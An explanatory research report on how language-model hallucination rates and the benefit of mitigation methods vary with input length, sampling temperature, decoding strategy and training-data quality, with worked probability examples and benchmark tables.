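# How hallucination suppression varies with input length, sampling temperature, decoding strategy and training-data quality in large language models

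## Hallucination rates and what it means for suppression to vary

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their output is fluent and often right, but all of them sometimes hallucinate, which means they present as fact a statement that is false or that the input documents do not support. Researchers have developed many methods to reduce hallucinations. How often a model hallucinates depends on several factors, and how much these methods help may depend on them too. This report covers four of these factors: input length, sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), decoding strategy (the rule for picking each next piece of text) and training-data quality.

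### How a model writes text

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. The model uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about whether the Bank of Canada will change interest rates, where the next word is "raise" with probability 0.6, "cut" with 0.3 and "hold" with 0.1. Scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 would produce these probabilities, because e raised to those powers is about 6, 3 and 1.

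The program then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "raise". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so in about one run out of ten the sentence continues with "hold". The program divides the scores by a number called the temperature before it computes the probabilities, and a low temperature favours the most probable token. The program then adds the chosen token to the input and repeats the computation. Ordinary generation doesn't go back to change a chosen token, and after "hold" the most probable continuations are reasons for holding.

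The program never compares the sentence with the world in this loop. The 0.6 describes how such a text tends to continue, given what the model learned in training, not how likely the bank is to raise rates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traces many factual errors to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text. No statement in that text is labelled true or false. Mistakes in spelling and bracket matching disappear as models grow, because both follow consistent patterns. But a model that has not picked up a pet's birthday from its data has no pattern to work it out from, and some date will still have the highest score.

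A high probability does not guarantee a correct answer. Pesaranghader and Li warn of high-confidence hallucinations, in which a model gives the same wrong answer almost every time. Making sampling less random does not correct these errors.

### What counts as an error

A hallucination can be a failure of faithfulness, which is agreement with the documents in the input, or of factuality, which is agreement with the facts of the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates a failure of faithfulness with a summary in which the US drug regulator rejects the first Ebola vaccine, although according to the source article the regulator approved it in 2019. *Why language models hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article of the same name, gives an example of a failure of factuality. The researchers asked an open-source model for the birthday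 of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to give a date only if it knew the answer. In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

A summary that accurately repeats an error in the article is faithful but false, while one that adds a true detail from the model's training is factual but unfaithful. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same two categories, but usage in the field is not settled. The 2025 taxonomy criticizes the existence of several overlapping schemes, and Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, also count logical contradictions as hallucinations. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things.

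Wrong answers also differ from abstentions, in which the model says that it does not know or that the source does not contain the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 factual questions, illustrates the difference with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong. If the model replies that it is not certain without checking a source, the graders mark the reply as not attempted rather than as a hallucination.

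Models with similar accuracy can have very different hallucination rates if one abstains more often. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its older model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. Its gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Both gave descriptions that matched the reference for 38.80% of the benchmark's entities, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30.00% and Gemma's was 58.67%, because Llama abstained more.

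The hallucination rate is the share of answers that contain a hallucination, but authors disagree about the denominator. OpenAI divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions. Jackson and colleagues divide it by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, which includes partial, wrong and missing answers. On the SimpleQA figures, their formula would give 26/78, or 33%, for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75/76, or 99%, for o4-mini.

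The gap can be wide for the best models too. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, on the current version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its net score (right minus wrong answers, per hundred questions) is 67, so it must be wrong on about 12% of all questions. Those wrong answers make up more than half of the 21% it does not get right, so its hallucination rate, as the benchmark defines it, exceeds 50%.

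For questions that have no supported answer, the usual measure is the fabrication rate, the share of them to which the model gives a specific answer anyway. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score a perfect zero on all these rates, so they mean little without the share of right answers. On the same benchmark, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a hallucination rate of only 8%, which wide knowledge is unlikely to explain. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about concepts that do not exist, found that the models that abstain most on these also tend to abstain more on real concepts.

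### The suppression effect, and what it means for it to vary

The suppression effect of a mitigation method is the fall in the hallucination rate when someone switches the method on and holds everything else fixed. One can state it as an absolute gain, in percentage points, or as a relative gain, the fraction of the errors that disappear. The two need not move together. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a researcher tests a method on short and on long inputs:

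| | Method off | Method on | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short inputs | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 50% |
| Long inputs | 40% | 25% | 15 points | 37.5% |

Input length clearly changes the hallucination rate, since errors double on long inputs with the method off. Whether it also changes the method's benefit is a separate question, though people often treat an answer to the first as an answer to the second. A team that tested only with the method on would see errors rise from 10% to 25% and might report that the method breaks down on long inputs. They couldn't justify that conclusion without also testing with the method off, and in this example the method removes more errors per hundred long questions than per hundred short ones.

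A change in the benefit is what statisticians call an interaction, a difference in the effect of one factor at different levels of another. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, set out the definition for trials in which each patient receives treatment A, treatment B, both or neither. With p₁₁ for the event rate under both treatments, p₁₀ under A alone, p₀₁ under B alone and p₀₀ under neither, the interaction on the absolute scale is

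p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀.

Let A be the method and B the long input. The sum is 25 − 10 − 40 + 20 = −5. With the method on, the error rate for long inputs is five points lower than the two separate effects would add up to. Subtracting the gain on long inputs from the gain on short ones also gives 10 − 15 = −5, which is why the quantity is called a difference of differences.

On the relative scale, the corresponding quantity is (p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁), where 1 means no interaction. Here it is (25 × 20) / (10 × 40) = 1.25. The method leaves 50% of the errors on short inputs and 62.5% on long ones, which is 1.25 times the share, so it is weaker on long inputs. It is also weaker on long inputs when measured by odds ratios, the third scale that Walter and Belo treat, where the value is 1.125.

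Both calculations are correct, but they use different definitions of "equally effective". If the method were equally effective on long inputs, the 40% rate would fall to 30% on the absolute scale (the same 10 points) and to 20% on the relative scale (the same half). Any result between 20% and 30%, including the invented 25%, is therefore more effective on the absolute scale and less effective on the relative one. Below 20%, the method would do better on long inputs on both scales, and above 30% it would do worse on both. One can say "more effective" or "less effective" without naming a scale only in those two ranges.

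Walter and Belo point out that the absence of an interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states more generally that if both factors affect the outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on the absolute scale, the relative scale or both. The claim that a method's benefit "depends on input length" is therefore nearly uninformative by itself, since it is true on some scale whenever the method and input length both affect the hallucination rate. It becomes informative when the scale, direction and size of the variation are specified.

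Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, gives an example in which a treatment raises an outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another, so the differences are equal but the ratios are 2 and 1.33. Bulbulia advises stating the scale before estimating anything, and preferring the absolute scale in most policy settings because differences in outcome levels are easier to act on. The absolute scale seems right for anyone deciding whether to deploy a method, since it shows how many wrong answers users avoid, which in the table is 150 per thousand long questions and 100 per thousand short ones. A researcher who wants to know whether the method catches a constant share of errors will look at the relative gain. Publishing all four rates lets readers calculate both measures.

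Averaging across input lengths hides how suppression varies between them. Over equal numbers of short and long inputs, the method cuts errors from 30% to 17.5%, but this 12.5-point reduction occurs at neither length. Walter and Belo warn that such pooled comparisons can mislead when an interaction exists, and that trials are often too small to detect one.

### Where the methods and the factors act

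The main mitigation methods are grounding, instructions to abstain, changes to decoding and changes to training. Grounding gives the model documents to answer from, often retrieved by a search system. Instructions to abstain tell the model to decline when the evidence is missing. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), such an instruction brought the hallucination rate to 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. Decoding changes alter the scores of tokens, or the choice among them, while the model writes. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) amplifies the difference between the predictions with and without the source document, and *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) adds to the scores of tokens that the source supports. Training changes alter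 the model itself. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded Qwen3-8B for both correct answers and expressions of uncertainty, after which the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one set and lost a little accuracy.

The four factors act at different stages. Training data act first, by shaping the model that computes the scores. Input length affects that computation, since every input token can influence the result. Temperature affects how the scores are converted to probabilities. The decoding strategy determines how the token is chosen, although contrastive decoding, the family that includes Shi and colleagues' method, also changes the scores.

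These positions give some reason to expect interactions. If training has left a wrong token with the highest score, greedy decoding will pick it every time, and a method that only makes token selection more cautious can do little to help. Grounding adds documents that also make the input longer, so it takes some care to measure the effect of grounding with all else fixed.

Lamba and colleagues sort the causes of hallucination by stage into data, training and inference (running the finished model). They suggest that incomplete training data may interact with unstable decoding and compound the errors. The idea is plausible, but they offer it as an illustration and do not measure it. Their comparison of mitigation methods lists headline results for each method, such as a 10-point gain in exact-match accuracy from retrieval on one question set. We cannot tell from such figures how the gain would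 change with a longer input or a higher temperature.

Most published sweeps, experiments that vary one setting across a range of values, measure only the hallucination rate. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measured the fabrication rates of 35 models across context lengths and temperatures. *HalluWorld* (2026) plots the hallucination rate against the number of terminal commands executed before the test question. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) comes closer to measuring the benefit of suppression. It swept five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and found no consistent improvement, but it tested a detector, which flags hallucinations after the model has produced them.

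*Context-Aware Cluster Decoding* (2026) compares a decoding method with the original procedure at several output lengths, which is the comparison needed here, but it measures answer quality rather than hallucination. Its models, which answer questions about images, scored 45.9 without the method and 52.2 with it at 16 tokens, and 33.0 and 47.8 at 1,024 tokens. The gain grew from 6.3 to 14.8 points, or from 14% to 45% in relative terms, so the method helped more on long outputs by either measure. Few studies make such comparisons for hallucination itself. One is *CoCoLex* (2025), which found in experiments on five legal datasets that existing decoding methods of the kind Shi and colleagues introduced improve faithfulness in short-range tasks but are less effective in long-range ones.

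## Input length

Some models now accept inputs of a million tokens or more, enough for several books. A longer input can cause errors in several ways. The model may fail to find the relevant fact, or may find it but confuse it with a similar passage. The fact may be in a part of the input that the model uses poorly. Length might also cause errors by itself, even when the model has found the fact and the input contains nothing similar to confuse it with. Adding text usually changes more than one of these factors, so a plot of errors against length cannot show which is responsible.

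### Attention dilution

A model passes information between tokens by a calculation called attention. For each token it processes, it scores the tokens so far for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information held at those tokens. The formula for the weights is the same one that turns token scores into probabilities. If one relevant token scores 10 higher than every other token, its weight among N tokens is

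e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + N − 1).

Since e¹⁰ is about 22,026, the weight is 22,026/23,025, or 0.96, among 1,000 tokens and 22,026/122,025, or 0.18, among 100,000. The relevant token still has the same score, but the small contributions of the others add up. *AdaRoPE* (2026), a paper on adapting models to longer inputs, calls this attention dilution. The score gap needed to keep the weight constant grows with the logarithm of N, so to get back to 0.96 among 100,000 tokens, the relevant token would need to score about 14.6 higher than the rest.

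The formula also shows how similar passages can draw attention away from the relevant one. A second token that scores 10 above the rest receives as much attention as 22,026 ordinary tokens. Among 1,000 tokens, it would cut the relevant token's weight from 0.96 to 0.49.

Real models run many attention calculations, called heads, side by side in every layer, and each head has its own scores. They also learn to send spare attention to the first few tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. In *FocuSFT* (2026), a conventionally fine-tuned model directed only 13.5% of its attention to the content of a 4,096-token sample. But a low attention weight does not always matter. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the right answer lost almost no probability until the weight on the relevant statement fell to about 0.35, and then it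 lost a great deal.

Designers can also counteract dilution by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with log N or by restricting attention to a shortlist of documents. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes both methods. The right factor depends on how the scores are distributed. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) derives the square root of log N under one assumption and log N under another, and *AdaRoPE* argues that different attention heads need different factors.

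The measured gains are modest. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), scaling by log N at 16,000 tokens raised accuracy from 99% to 100% when the model had to find a single item, from 92% to 98% when there were several keys, and only from 17% to 19% when the model had to follow a chain of variables. Dilution is therefore probably not the main reason the model fails at following chains.

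### Position and distractors

*Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2024) made position the best-known explanation for errors on long inputs by reporting that models use information at the beginning or end of an input better than information in the middle. Newer models don't always show this pattern, and the effect of position seems to depend on the task. For *Context Rot* (2025), Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software, hid a sentence at 11 different positions in long texts, tested 18 models and found that position made no notable difference. But when Chroma asked models to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it, they placed the different word most accurately when it came early.

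Chroma's tests give clearer evidence on distractors, which are passages that resemble the answer but don't answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. The answer was to write every week, and a distractor gave a college professor's advice to write every day. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the loss grew with input length. Accuracy also fell faster with length when the question and the sentence containing the answer were less similar in meaning. The better models handled these less similar pairs well in short inputs, which suggests that in long inputs they had trouble finding the sentence rather than understanding it.

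Some of these failures were abstentions rather than hallucinations. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models most often gave a confident but wrong answer. Chroma also gave models chat histories of about 113,000 tokens and compared the results with prompts of about 300 tokens that held only the relevant parts. All the models did much better on the short prompts. The Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they abstained on the long prompts, but they had the lowest hallucination rates in the distractor test. Ranking the models by lost accuracy would therefore give a different order from ranking them by hallucination rate.

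### Length by itself

*Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy and colleagues, 2024), an early study, showed in Liu's summary that padding can degrade reasoning even in short inputs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out every explanation except length. They split short problems that models usually solve into evidence and a question, then put the evidence at the start, the question at the end and up to 30,000 tokens of padding in between. The problems were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), programming (HumanEval) and sums of three variables from a list of 50.

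In a separate run, the model was asked to recite the evidence and question word for word, to check that it could still find the evidence. With 30,000 tokens of essays as padding, Llama-3.1-8B recited 97% of the multiple-choice problems exactly, the same share as without padding, but its accuracy in answering them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. On the sums, 7,500 tokens of padding lowered its recitation score by 8 points and its accuracy by 59.

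Du and colleagues then removed the distraction step by step. They replaced the essays with whitespace, and then masked the padding, so that the model could not attend to it but the evidence stayed just as far from the question. In another test they put the whitespace first and the evidence directly before the question. These are Llama's losses at 30,000 tokens, in percentage points:

| Task | Accuracy without padding | Essays | Whitespace | Masked padding | Whitespace first, evidence next to question |
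|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 96–97% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| GSM8K | 86–88% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| MMLU | 63% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| HumanEval | 57% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |

Mistral-7B, the other open model, also lost accuracy in every condition. Du and colleagues report overall losses of 13.9% to 85%, but that range does not describe all five models. They gave the three commercial models only the whitespace test. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, 1 on MMLU and none on the sums, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. Claude's figures call for caution because its published rows for the sums and HumanEval are identical. The researchers ran each experiment once.

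All of these figures measure task accuracy, not fabrication. In the paper's opening example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly works out that x2 is 100 but then replies that it cannot determine x3. The grader counts this needless abstention as an error, although the model did not make up a number.

In the table, Llama did worse on all four tasks with masked padding than with visible whitespace. If masking only removed distraction, it should have helped. Liu suggests that it hurts because it leaves a long gap in the tokens' position numbers, which does not occur in training. To test this, Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in text of fixed length and asked Qwen2.5-1.5B for the code. With 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence as filler, the model was right 96% to 99% of the time.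 When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%.

Whitespace also affects accuracy. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text, 53.9% with that text masked and 36.0% with whitespace. Much of the effect that Du and colleagues attribute to length may therefore come from their unusual padding. This objection does not apply to their essay condition, but essays add content as well as length.

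Liu concludes that competing statements, rather than input length, reduce accuracy. When statements in the same format as the evidence replaced the neutral filler, accuracy at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens fell to between 11% and 21%. Almost all of the loss came from statements that gave the river a different code. In shorter inputs, accuracy across five models was at least 97% without such a contradiction and 25% to 52% with at least one. The average number of contradictions rose from 0.8 at 512 tokens to 50.5 at 32,768, so a plot of accuracy against length alone would have made length look like the cause. But if two sentences give the river different codes and nothing marks one as correct, even a perfect reader can only guess. The experiment shows that contradictions in the input are harmful, but it is weaker evidence about passages that are merely similar. Distractors that shared only the format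 made almost no difference.

Other evidence is mixed. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) reports similar success rates after noise more than doubled the input's length, as long as the number of items to process stayed the same. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), accuracy declined as more irrelevant text surrounded the same evidence. Length alone seems nearly harmless for looking up a single fact in inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, at least in the small model that Liu tested at that length. Its effect on reasoning is still an open question, since Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond about 4,000 tokens.

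### Hallucination in summaries and document answers

Researchers have measured how accuracy changes with input length more often than how hallucination does. *LongNovel* (2026), a set of summaries of novels for testing hallucination detectors at 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, describes the link between length and hallucination as largely unexplored. It fixes the share of hallucinated summaries at half for every length, so it cannot show how the hallucination rate changes with length.

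The largest summarisation test comes from Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection. For the leaderboard it introduced in late 2025, models summarise more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, and a detector flags summaries that the article does not support. When Vectara sorted the articles into ten groups by length, the hallucination rate tended to rise with length. However, the long articles may be harder for reasons other than length. The prompt also limits a summary to 20% of the article's length, so longer articles allow longer summaries, with more room for mistakes.

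Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found no such rise over a smaller range. Llama-3.1-8B wrote long summaries of Wikipedia text, and GPT-4 checked each summary sentence against the source. Faithfulness was 83.3% for sources of 1,000 tokens, 78.9% at 3,000 and 86.8% at 8,000. On a different metric, scored from 0 to 1, Mistral-7B's summaries improved slightly, from an average of 0.81 at 1,000 tokens to 0.85 at 8,000.

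Errors were instead most common at the end of the summary. With 8,000-token sources, Llama's score on the same scale fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of the summary to 0.61 in the last. Yang and colleagues link this decline to a shift in attention. As Llama generated more of the summary, it attended more to its own earlier sentences and less to the source. Mistral showed neither the shift nor the decline.

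*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports faithfulness scores from 0.151 to 0.674 for summaries of whole books. These are well below the scores in earlier tests on short texts, but those tests used different texts and scoring methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of length.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* found that most models fabricated more often at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000 when answering questions about documents. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, 2026) shows how well some models resist fabrication on far longer inputs. The benchmark has 204 claims about figures that a company never discussed in its earnings call, such as DocuSign's carbon emissions, so the correct reply is "not mentioned". The rest of the input is filled with transcripts from other companies, which often do discuss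 such figures.

In Dilmegani's test, GPT-5.5 was right on 98.1% of the claims and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 73.0%, both with a million tokens of input, while GPT-5.4-mini was right on 33.3% with 250,000 tokens. The choice of model can therefore matter more than a fourfold difference in length. The position of the transcript made no consistent difference. Dilmegani tested each model at only one length, so the results do not show how a model's accuracy changes as the input grows.

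### Mitigation on long inputs

If long inputs cause errors even when the model can find the evidence, one remedy is to shorten the input. Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant passages, then gave it only those passages and the question in a fresh prompt. They tested this recite-then-answer method with Mistral-7B on GSM8K problems padded with essays. The last column gives the relative gain, calculated from their figures.

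| Padding (tokens) | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, recite first | Absolute gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% | 5.6 points | 19% |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% | 22.1 points | 44% |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% | 23.3 points | 41% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% | 27.5 points | 47% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% | 31.2 points | 48% |

The method helped much more on padded inputs than on unpadded ones in both absolute and relative terms, so the interaction between the method and padding doesn't depend on the choice of scale. Most of the change in the relative gain came with the first 3,750 tokens. Beyond that, the method removed between 41% and 48% of the errors, and the absolute gain kept growing because there were more errors to remove.

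GPT-4o showed a different pattern on two question sets from RULER, a long-input benchmark where the model must pick the relevant documents out of many. On the harder set, the gain was 2.0 points at 4,000 tokens, 4.0 at 32,000 and 2.2 at 128,000. On the easier set, it fell from 1.8 points at 4,000 tokens to zero at 128,000. GPT-4o had fewer errors to remove, and the recitation step probably also became harder, because a longer RULER input contains more documents to choose from, whereas the evidence in the GSM8K test was always a single block at the start. Du and colleagues recommend the method only where the model can retrieve accurately. If the model copies out the wrong document, the second prompt will not contain the right one.

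A search system can also select which parts of a long input the model reads. Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, asked four open models questions about patient histories that averaged 35,000 tokens. They compared supplying the full history with supplying only the parts that a search ranked closest to the question. Overall accuracy was generally highest when the models received retrieved excerpts, alone or with short extracted facts, even though they then read far less text.

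Of the 1,000 questions, 286 rested on a premise the history did not support, and the model had to reject the premise or say it could not answer. Doing well on answerable questions did not guarantee success on these, so the gain in accuracy does not imply an equal fall in fabrication. Cutting the history without a search is riskier, because when models saw only the most recent hospital stays, accuracy on answerable questions dropped the most as the evidence lay further back.

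Yang and colleagues compared several methods for summarising 7,000-token sources. The last fifth of the summary had the most errors, with a baseline faithfulness score of 0.64. Splitting the source into chunks, summarising each and merging the results raised that score to 0.75. AdaCAD, a decoding method that strengthens the influence of the source, raised the average score of the first four fifths from 0.74 to 0.80 but left the last fifth at 0.64.

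There is less evidence on whether instructions to be cautious keep working as inputs grow. Omar, Sorin and Collins (2025, *Communications Medicine*) wrote 300 patient cases that each contained one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that does not exist. Each case had a short and a long version with the same medical content. A prompt that told models to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty cut the rate at which they elaborated on the invented detail from 65.9% to 44.2% overall, and from 64.1% to 43.1% for the long versions.

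If the two versions count equally in the average, the error rate for the short versions must have fallen from about 67.7% to 45.3%. On that assumption, the prompt removed about a third of the errors at both lengths, and the models did slightly better with the longer text. But even the long versions are brief case descriptions, and a model that follows such a prompt in a brief case may not follow it after 100,000 tokens of records.

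## Sampling temperature

Setting the temperature to zero, the usual advice for keeping a model factual, helps if the model ranks the right answer first and errors come from sampling lower-ranked ones. But zero temperature amounts to greedy decoding, which picks the top-ranked answer every time, even when it is wrong. The effect of temperature on the hallucination rate therefore depends on how often the model ranks the right answer first and how often it ranks a wrong one first.

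### The formula and an example

If the model gives token i the score zᵢ, the token's probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where exp(x) is e to the power x and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the scores stay as they are. At T = 0 the formula would require dividing by zero, so programs treat zero as an instruction to decode greedily, although even then two runs on the same input can differ slightly.

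Dividing the scores by T has the same effect as raising each T = 1 probability to the power 1/T and then dividing by the total. In the sentence about the Bank of Canada, the probabilities at T = 1 were 0.6 for "raise", 0.3 for "cut" and 0.1 for "hold". At T = 0.5 the power is 2. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which sum to 0.46, so "raise" gets 0.36/0.46, or 0.78. At T = 2 the power is one half, and the same steps with square roots give "raise" 0.47.

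| Token | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raise | 1 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| cut | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| hold | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Lowering the temperature helps if "raise" is correct. If "cut" is the right answer, lowering the temperature from 2 to 0.5 reduces the chance of producing it from 0.33 to 0.20, and greedy decoding never produces that answer.

Temperature does not change the order of the tokens by probability. The ratio of two probabilities is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T), which is above 1 at every temperature if zᵢ is the larger score. A correct token in second place therefore always has a probability below one half. In this example, the probability of "cut" peaks at about 0.34, near T = 4. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and a high temperature also gives more weight to the many that make no sense in the sentence.

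### How a benchmark can look flat

Suppose a benchmark has 700 questions, and on each of them the model's top three answers have the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The correct answer is in first place on 300 questions and in second place on 400. These are the expected numbers of right answers:

| Temperature | Correct answer ranked first (300) | Correct answer ranked second (400) | All 700 | Accuracy |
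|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 235 | 78 | 313 | 45% |
| 1 | 180 | 120 | 300 | 43% |
| 2 | 142 | 134 | 276 | 39% |

Accuracy is the same at T = 0 (greedy decoding) and T = 1, but about 240 questions have a different outcome. At T = 1, the model loses 120 of the correct answers it gave at T = 0 and correctly answers 120 questions it had missed. Total accuracy therefore doesn't show the effect of temperature on individual questions.

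Accuracy can also stay flat because the answers hardly change. If the top answer has a probability of 0.99, moving from T = 0 to T = 1 changes one answer in a hundred. Distinguishing this from gains and losses that cancel out requires comparing the answers question by question.

### Average results at different temperatures

In published tests, averages usually move very little. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked models 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree. For example, different websites give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 or 27 August 1910. The models had to answer from memory. Complete recall means that the answer contains every documented account and nothing wrong. Failed recall means that it contains no documented account or includes a wrong one. The researchers ran four open models at both temperatures and kept everything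 else fixed:

| Model | Complete recall, T = 0 | Complete recall, T = 1 | Failed recall, T = 0 | Failed recall, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.81% | 16.00% | 26.69% | 27.79% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.93% | 20.66% | 22.67% | 23.03% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.49% | 22.67% | 23.03% | 24.41% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.33% | 11.79% | 30.44% | 29.52% |

Complete recall changed by at most 0.46 points. Failed recall, which is closer to a hallucination rate, changed by up to 1.37 points and was lower at T = 0 for three of the four models. Failed recall also counts abstentions and failed generations, so it is not a pure measure of hallucination. Including failed generations was still the right choice, because excluding them would make a temperature setting that produces broken output look better than it is.

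Pan and colleagues also compared the two runs question by question with McNemar's test, which checks whether more verdicts changed in one direction than in the other. No difference in complete recall was significant (every p-value was at least 0.53). Gemma's complete answers fell from 129 at T = 1 to 124 at T = 0. If only those five verdicts had changed, the p-value would have been about 0.06. For it to reach 0.53, at least 41 verdicts (just under 4% of the set) must have changed, for example 23 one way and 18 the other, so some gains and losses cancelled out.

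Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, tested questions about supplied documents instead of memory. Their benchmark has 1,200 questions on 100 Wikipedia excerpts, plus versions in which invented names and numbers replace the real ones. In a third of the questions the document does not contain the answer, and the model should reply that it cannot be determined. Two models answered at three temperatures, with three runs at each temperature above zero:

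| Model | Documents | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Real | 69.67% | 69.42% | 68.81% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Invented | 66.48% | 66.02% | 65.33% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Real | 91.67% | 91.61% | 91.00% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Invented | 88.78% | 88.69% | 88.06% |

Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.2 points in all four rows. Tighidet and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the models' advantage on real documents depended on temperature. That advantage changed by at most 0.3 points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero.

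The prompt in this test called for a single short line, so few tokens were sampled and there were few chances for error. Longer answers carry more risk. If each sampled token has a 0.1% chance of introducing a false detail, the risk is about 0.5% for a five-token answer and 18% for a 200-token answer.

*HalluHard (2026)*, a benchmark of difficult conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding, found that temperature had a negligible effect on hallucination rates. It cites Omar and colleagues, who similarly found that temperature zero did not significantly reduce hallucinations. This may be because the prompts in their patient cases already contained the invented detail, and elaborating on it was probably the most likely continuation. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* found mostly small differences in overall accuracy between temperatures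 on long documents.

### A model that declined sharply

Falcon-7B, an older open model, is an exception. Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, gave four models of about seven billion parameters health questions together with the relevant source text. They broke each answer into simple statements of the form subject, relation, object, and scored the similarity between those statements and the reference answer from 0 to 1. These are the averages for 400 consumer-health questions:

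| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.657 | 0.659 | 0.658 | 0.641 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.689 | 0.706 | 0.702 | 0.693 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.649 | 0.657 | 0.652 | 0.644 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.604 | 0.609 | 0.556 | 0.466 |

Falcon lost 23% of its score between T = 0 and T = 1, nearly all of it above T = 0.3. Its similarity to the source text, which is closer to a measure of faithfulness, fell from 0.646 to 0.520. On a set of biomedical research questions, its similarity to the reference answers fell from 0.454 to 0.385. A lower score does not necessarily mean more errors, because true but irrelevant statements would also reduce similarity.

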